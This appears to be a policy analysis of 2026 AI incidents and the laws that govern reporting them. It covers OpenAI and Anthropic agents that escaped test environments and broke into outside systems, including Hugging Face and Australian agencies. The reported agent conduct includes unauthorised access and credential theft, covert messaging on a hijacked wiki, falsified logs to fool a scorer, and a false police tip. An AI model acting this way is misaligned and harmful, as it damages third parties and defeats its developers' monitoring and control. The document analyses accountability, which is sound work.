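Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. They acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a bad experience for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They say this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different. Turning down a fee does not remove this pressure, because future access is probably worth more to METR than a fee.

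Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that their report contained almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

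The investigators' praise is reasonable because they were comparing their access with what outsiders usually get, which is no access at all. They learned far more about the agents than outsiders normally learn about a failure inside an AI company. OpenAI also invited them back twice. If it had stopped after two days, their report would have missed the altered logs.

But Calvin is right about the gap. Unlike this inquiry, Quinn Emanuel's for Cruise concentrated on who in the company knew what, and when. No outsider has published anything similar about OpenAI. The company's account of 27 June does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, or whether anyone told them what the other team had seen in May. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

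Because safeguards were excluded, no outsider has checked OpenAI's claim that the current version of its AI monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI used the monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs, but had not applied them to these evaluations. The claim may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors when it already knew what had happened.

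A second source on the missing monitoring appeared in late September, when *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the opening of a New York Times story based partly on internal messages. According to the story, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the company added no new security measures.

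OpenAI's August summary acknowledges that the monitors were not running on these evaluations, but does not mention that employees had complained about monitoring. If the emails were about the same kind of testing, the summary is a clear case of selective evidence, because it presents the lack of monitoring as something OpenAI recognised afterwards, although its executives had already received a written warning. The outside investigators could not have corrected this, because the emails fell outside the dates and questions their investigation covered.

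Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

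## AI incidents disclosed months later

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 breach of its systems and announced it within days. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had got into a website run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health scheme. The agency learned of this only when OpenAI emailed it 83 days later, and the public found out two weeks after that.

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website where researchers can look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI had asked an experimental model that lacked the safeguards of its public products how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When the model could not find the figures, it went looking behind the public pages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which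 the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

### Where the 97 days went

| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI has a record of the breach, 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Notification | 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 |
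| Inside government | 10 September | Prime minister tells the public, 24 September | 14 |

The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the team may have known earlier, so the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum.

Detection took longer than any other stage. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, and without that attack it might never have looked. A deadline that runs from the day a company learns of an incident would not have shortened this stage. If NHTSA's five-day limit for serious crashes had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 17 August, 59 days after it happened.

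OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed the notification because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it was better to share partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). This explanation would be more convincing if the email had been thorough, but it was five paragraphs long, and OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public report security flaws. OpenAI also had better contacts in the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said Altman did not mention the breach, though Altman may not have known about it.

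The government then caused further delay. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message until 2:12 p.m. on Friday. They began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, with help from security testers. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived.

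In the email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian and others, says Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing that day, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. The complaint was fair, but his officials could have had the briefing more than a week earlier. The tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

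### What the agent did inside the portal

OpenAI has given at least three accounts of the breach, and they don't match. In the email of 10 September, it said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. According to the email, the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials.

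OpenAI's first public account, two weeks later, was narrower. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said at the time that the agent had also written files to an internal server, and Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did not support this. Anyone comparing the two public statements that day would have thought the prime minister was going beyond the evidence. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia privately about the test file, which supported part of his claim.

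The third account came on 28 September in OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI now said that the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI may have learned about the credentials only after sending the email. If so, it still had an important fact wrong after spending four weeks investigating before it notified anyone.

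The government's account has been broadly similar to the third one. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and had written data to a government database. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, officials said the agent accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Marles played down the loss, saying that the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. He compared what the agent did to climbing a fence that was not very high.

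Some outsiders doubted that the agent had bypassed any access restriction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access. The portal's own code requested statistics from an address that needed no login, so the agent may have been following the portal's instructions. The Record also suggested that the written files could be chart images, which the portal had generated on every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was still unclear whether this was a hack.

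The innocent explanation has become harder to defend. After The Record published its analysis, OpenAI admitted that the model had run commands and taken credentials, and drawing a chart requires neither. Creating a small test file and reading it back also sounds much more like checking whether the server would accept files than like drawing a chart. The agency's own staff confirmed that the vulnerability existed.

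By early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not determine what it wrote or where. The claim that it saw no personal records rests on OpenAI's review and on what the government says it believes. Services Australia is a weak second source because its own monitoring missed the breach. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

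### The other Australian websites

Albanese had announced one breach. Four days later OpenAI named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, gives the date on which it told each one:

| Agency | What OpenAI says its models did | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, wrote files | 10 September |
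| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to download settings and survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved system settings and logs through a public crime map | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public statistics, and failed to get past access controls | 24 September |

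OpenAI found all of this activity in mid-August, so the last agency to be notified had waited about six weeks, until the day Albanese's announcement made the news. OpenAI said the activity at the institute had not met its disclosure thresholds, because the access seemed consistent with public access. It did not say what the thresholds were.

The institute's case is the most troubling of the four for anyone designing a reporting rule. According to the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent that entered the Medicare portal had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. The failed attempt was a near miss and the start of the same episode, but OpenAI left it out when it first notified the government. A company that decides for itself what to report will tend to report only successful break-ins, though the institute would surely have wanted to know about the failed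 attempt.

The number of government websites OpenAI had confirmed rose to at least five by the hearing on 6 October, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a notice about a sixth.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI's review extends beyond Australia. By 6 October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was using AI models running on around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

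The public has seen less of this. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month on four newly disclosed incidents. Because one case can involve several organisations, comparing the number of published cases with the number of notified organisations doesn't show how many of those organisations appear in a published case.

Some evidence comes from outside OpenAI. Reuters tied an earlier incident at a German website to the company. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, said that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian health institute and two American sites in May and June, using standard techniques for breaking into web servers. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases already under review, which implies that some of it did not.

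### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, also reviewed its records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

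Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR, the evaluator that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity".

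That wording did not rule out milder incidents, and a month later Anthropic disclosed some. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form could not load the copy, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that it did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August. The forms were incomplete visa applications, and the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. The August applications are more worrying because Anthropic had already publicly reported that its models were reaching real systems during tests.

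Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay was in detection. Police still criticised the delay, understandably, because a false homicide tip can waste detectives' time from the day it arrives.

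Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. Its public report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), named none of the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Anthropic said it withheld these details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because they had asked it to. Press reports identified the State Department and the Philadelphia police the same day.

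Anthropic reasonably withheld the names of vulnerable organisations, but without them readers cannot check its judgement of severity. The company considers the October cases significantly less serious than the earlier four. Yet in one category, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which is similar to what OpenAI's model did to the Medicare portal. The difference may lie in what the models did next, but the report leaves out that kind of detail.

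Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. The search was broad, but it had already missed one set of transcripts, and the false tip from July came to light only after the search of 481 million transcripts.

### Candour, blindness or pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these disclosures over about three months. They may have become more open, only recently started looking for incidents, or worried that someone else would disclose them first. Dividing the delay between incident and disclosure into stages helps to separate these explanations, because each concerns a different stage.

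The most natural explanation for slow detection is that the companies did not know what their systems were doing. Both had kept enormous numbers of transcripts that nobody had read. But when a company says it did not know, outsiders have to trust its own date of discovery. If an engineer saw an alert in June and closed it, the Medicare breach was detected almost immediately but not reported for nearly three months. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misusing its internal systems weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

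Ordinary records, such as security alerts, on-call notes, and logs of who opened which file and when, would show when a company first noticed an incident. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at the company or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed anomalous activity before 23 July. It also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office had asked about this before, and wrote that Anthropic's first response had not addressed it.

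Pressure seems to explain when the companies began their searches. OpenAI started its review after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. Anthropic published its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in that breach. It found the fourth when it was about to give transcripts to an outside evaluator, who might have found it too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A government body that tests a developer's models may have its own record of an incident.

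Future disclosures will be weaker evidence of a company's willingness to volunteer bad news. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) wrote in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration responded to Anthropic's October report by demanding that developers disclose such incidents.

A company shows its candour most clearly when it reports something that nobody else was likely to find. OpenAI's email to Services Australia meets this standard, despite the delay and the choice of inbox. Its statement of 24 September falls short because the prime minister was already talking about the breach, and OpenAI told the public less than it had told the agency. This shows that a company can be fairly candid with a victim while being selective about what it tells everyone else.

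A stronger test would compare OpenAI's cases with Transluce's list, incident by incident. If OpenAI had already found nearly everything on the list and told those affected, that would be good evidence that its review was thorough and its notifications honest. If many incidents were missing from OpenAI's cases, outsiders would need its internal records to know whether it had overlooked them or withheld them. Transluce would also have to show that the agents were OpenAI's.

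Detection times over the next year should also help show whether the companies disclosed incidents late only because they hadn't detected them. If so, and if they have since fixed their monitoring, they should find new incidents within hours or days. Anthropic's false police tip took about two months to find, which suggests that at least one company had not fixed its monitoring by September.

Albanese said the Australian inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over a breach that the government might never have discovered without the company. Hoefer points out that a candid report also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. This gives a company some reason to stay quiet about what it finds, and perhaps a stronger reason not to search its old logs.

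## What AI incident reporting laws require

OpenAI and Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report most of the incidents they disclosed in 2026. California's law on reporting AI incidents has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has one. The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties, one for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and one for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the known incidents either fall below these laws' reporting thresholds or only arguably meet them.

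| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Providers of the system |
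| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest harms |
| Content | Four items, updates optional | Little more than a date and a summary | Relevant facts and corrective measures, with regular updates under the code | A first report that may be incomplete, then a full one |
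| Public access | None, except anonymised yearly totals | Exempt from public records law | Confidential | Confidential |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states within the Act's limits |

### The state laws

SB 53 applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to.

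The text of the reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to the state has to include:

- the date of the incident
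- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Under California's law, a developer that learns more after filing a report "may" amend it. If the law had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have copied its 21 July announcement into its report and added a sentence on why the incident qualified. That announcement did not mention the roughly 700 agents that took part or the warning signs that staff had seen in May and June, and OpenAI would not have been required to add either fact later. By contrast, the federal crash-reporting order requires a company that learns something new about a serious crash to update its narrative by the middle of the next month.

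The reporting deadline also depends on what counts as "discovering" an incident. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attacks on Hugging Face, which would have made a report due on 4 August. Its on-call staff had already understood on 27 June that agents were using an internal system as a message board and a way into the network. If that counted as discovering the incident, the report was due on 12 July, the day before the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

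The emergency office keeps the reports confidential. From 1 January 2027, it must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. Only a handful of companies train models this large, and few kinds of incident must be reported, so the first report could easily show none. A reader would not know whether there had been no incidents or only incidents that did not have to be reported.

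The law also lets members of the public report incidents through the confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's guide, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In principle, a company that an AI agent has broken into could file its own account, and the office could compare it with the developer's. The office has to review only the developers' reports, however, and "may" review the others.

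Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state could learn about models like OpenAI's unreleased prototype from these summaries before anything goes wrong. The word "any" is a weakness because the requirement applies only when a developer makes an assessment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a company has a reason to skip assessments, or to do them less rigorously, if only a completed assessment creates a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

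The reporting section does not let the emergency office demand logs or question staff. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has separate investigative powers and has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

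New York cuts the deadline to 72 hours and allows higher fines for repeat violations. Its law otherwise has much the same limits, because New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words. Illinois's SB 315 therefore adds a third state that could receive a report, but it doesn't make any new kind of incident reportable.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach met the state definition

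The shared definition has four categories:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
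3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents, but that alone is not enough for the third category. Arnold and Llerena therefore concentrated on the fourth. They wrote in July, and evidence that came out in August changes part of their answer.

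They thought the agents' behavior might count as deception because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In August, outside investigators reported that at least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified to fool an automated scorer, which is deception on almost any definition. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer only marks a test and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". That argument seems weak because the agents falsified the same logs that a monitor would have to read.

 

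An agent also deceived the victim by submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but this falls outside the definition, which counts only deception of the developer.

The law's exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measured hacking ability in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that its designers had contemplated an attack on a real company. This part of the definition is therefore arguably met.

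KQED describes an episode from April that would be harder to classify. A researcher testing an early version of Anthropic's Mythos asked it to escape from a closed environment and get a message out. The model did so, then also built itself a route to the wider internet. The researcher had designed the test to elicit the escape, but perhaps not the internet connection.

The catastrophic risk requirement is the hardest to satisfy. The statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen, so the breach was the right kind of event, but it was far smaller than a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena observe that greater hacking ability increases the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this incident was a long way from mass injury. Someone could reply that hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company shows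 a good deal about future risk. The statute gives no measure of "materially", so both readings are possible.

A California official told Mission Local that the breach fell below the state's threshold. The state argues that not every cyber incident should be reportable. That is partly reasonable, since the FDA's experience with device reports shows that a regulator can receive more reports than it can usefully read. But there are few frontier developers, and California's form takes minutes to fill in. A robotaxi company has to report a crash that sends one person to hospital, so it is odd that an AI developer does not have to report a model that breaks into another company's servers.

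The definition also requires a developer to know, before it files, whether a model deceived anyone or whether an incident points to greater risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because finding out usually takes the kind of information that a report is meant to produce. Investigators found the altered logs, for example, only on their third visit, weeks after OpenAI had announced its part in the breach. A developer could honestly decide in July that it had nothing to report, and evidence found by the end of August could show that it was wrong.

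Other incidents from 2026 also fall outside this definition. The Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip misled the police rather than Anthropic. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal took files and credentials, but nobody was hurt. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable under the first category only if it causes death or injury.

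California's legislature passed a broader reporting rule in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, was state senator Scott Wiener's first on AI safety. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener softened his second bill, which became SB 53, to overcome industry opposition, according to KQED. He told the station that he still considers the law strong, but that the work is not finished.

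### The European duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

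The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

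This definition is much broader than the American one. A serious injury to one person is enough, and the model need not have deceived anyone. But the definition still requires harm. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act for describing many of these terms vaguely.

A voluntary code of practice adds more detailed reporting rules. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives its deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also sets limits of two days for disrupted infrastructure and ten for a death. A company that signs it must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep its records for five years. It must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any failure of safeguards.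 OpenAI excluded its safeguards from the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but a report that followed the code would have had to cover any failure in them.

OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta declined to in 2025. A company that has not signed still has the duty under Article 55, but its only deadline is "without undue delay".

Companies that follow the code also track near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the term appears nowhere in the AI Act. Under the code, companies consider near misses when identifying risks, and a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The company does not have to report each near miss to the AI Office, so the office could learn about one months later, through a revised document, or not at all.

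Hennis also quotes a line in the code stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That line reassures a company about the AI Office, but it gives little protection against a plaintiff elsewhere who wants to use the report to show what the company knew and when.

### Whether the EU duty covers models that nobody has released

European lawyers disagree about the Hugging Face breach for a different reason than American lawyers do. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models before release. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The evaluation was internal, the main model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

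The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI's test arguably became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face, although the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to get out.

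Unlike Küsters, the lawyers Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that OpenAI had to report this breach (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Lawfare, 2026). But they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

Whether Article 55 applied could depend on which models OpenAI happened to be testing. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so the AI Office has a fairly direct argument that it did. Outside investigators attributed about 95% of the agents to the unreleased prototype. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype that week, the damage to Hugging Face might have been much the same, but the AI Office would not have had this argument. OpenAI could also object that it ran Sol with some safeguards switched off, in a form that no customer could use.

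Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. SB 53 handles this better because it covers internal use, and the form includes a question about it. Still, a model that breaks into a company's servers may fall outside the European duty because it is unreleased, and outside the Californian one because it has not hurt anyone.

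### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Given the legal doubts, OpenAI may have reported more than the law required. Its record of reporting other incidents is harder to establish.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. TNW and Hennis wrote in September that the European Commission had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The accounts seem to draw on the same remarks by Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". One side may have misunderstood which incident he was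 discussing.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about OpenAI. Hennis doubts that the wiki met the Act's definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. If OpenAI reported it anyway, it was being cautious. Euractiv infers from the missing report that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot even check whether one exists. Regnier also declined to say when the report he was discussing arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

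Euractiv reported a clearer omission. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. If OpenAI's account is right, it may not have been required to file one. The AI Office would still want to see the evidence for that, but a company that decides it has nothing to report does not send the office any evidence.

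### The Commission's power to ask questions

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal from the market and impose fines. By October it had used the first of these powers. After judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, it sent both companies formal requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the details.

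In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know by late November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about numbers is the most valuable because a company that has to give a total must also account for the events it decided not to report. An incident report describes only one event that the company decided was reportable. According to TNW, the Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. Such fines could apply to companies that disclose evidence selectively.

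The Commission can use this power only when it knows enough to ask, and it asked about these incidents after the companies and their victims had made them public. It also cannot easily tell whether an answer is complete, because the companies hold the logs. Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

### The delayed duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, biometrics and access to essential services, as well as AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident,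 or ten days if somebody died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

Several of its clauses would have helped in earlier cases. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report but must follow it with a complete one. Cruise, by contrast, told NHTSA at ten days that it had nothing to add. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This is a partial duty to preserve evidence, since it covers the system but not the logs. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

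The Act also requires companies that deploy high-risk systems to inform the provider and the authorities immediately when they identify a serious incident. American hospitals, by contrast, usually report serious injuries from medical devices only to the manufacturer. If deployers comply, European authorities will be able to compare deployers' reports with providers' reports.

For medical devices and some other products that already have equivalent reporting rules, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. These reports could reveal failures that the FDA's form cannot show. For example, a diagnostic tool that misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in another might count as discriminatory. But the duty to report incidents does not require anyone to compare results between groups.

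None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* confirms that the postponement includes incident reporting. The regulation also sends some reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly where one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. That should let the AI Office connect a failure in a hiring tool, for example, with a fault in the underlying model.

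### Federal action in the United States, and Australia's plans

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella list the older laws that might apply:

- Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data.
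- Some federal laws require similar notices in industries such as healthcare and finance.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers, for example by concealing known security weaknesses.

A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing can easily fall outside all of these laws. The trade commission's power comes closest to a rule against selective evidence, but the commission can use it only once it suspects a company of concealing something.

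Bills before Congress have included the AI Incident Reporting Act. Merken and Scarcella describe one proposal that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Companies would have to report such behaviour even if it caused no harm, so the proposal would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps the message boards that OpenAI's agents had built in May. Senators were also considering a bill that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that AI companies were taking precautions.

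The White House has moved faster than Congress. After Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October 2026, a White House task force demanded that developers disclose such incidents immediately. The same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and partner agencies issued voluntary practices. Companies can ignore voluntary practices without breaking the law, and their compliance with a demand that no statute backs depends on how much they want to stay on good terms with the government.

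California's SB 53 could make voluntary federal reporting guidance enforceable, but only against developers that opt in. The state's emergency office can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state's, but it violates California law if it fails to meet that standard.

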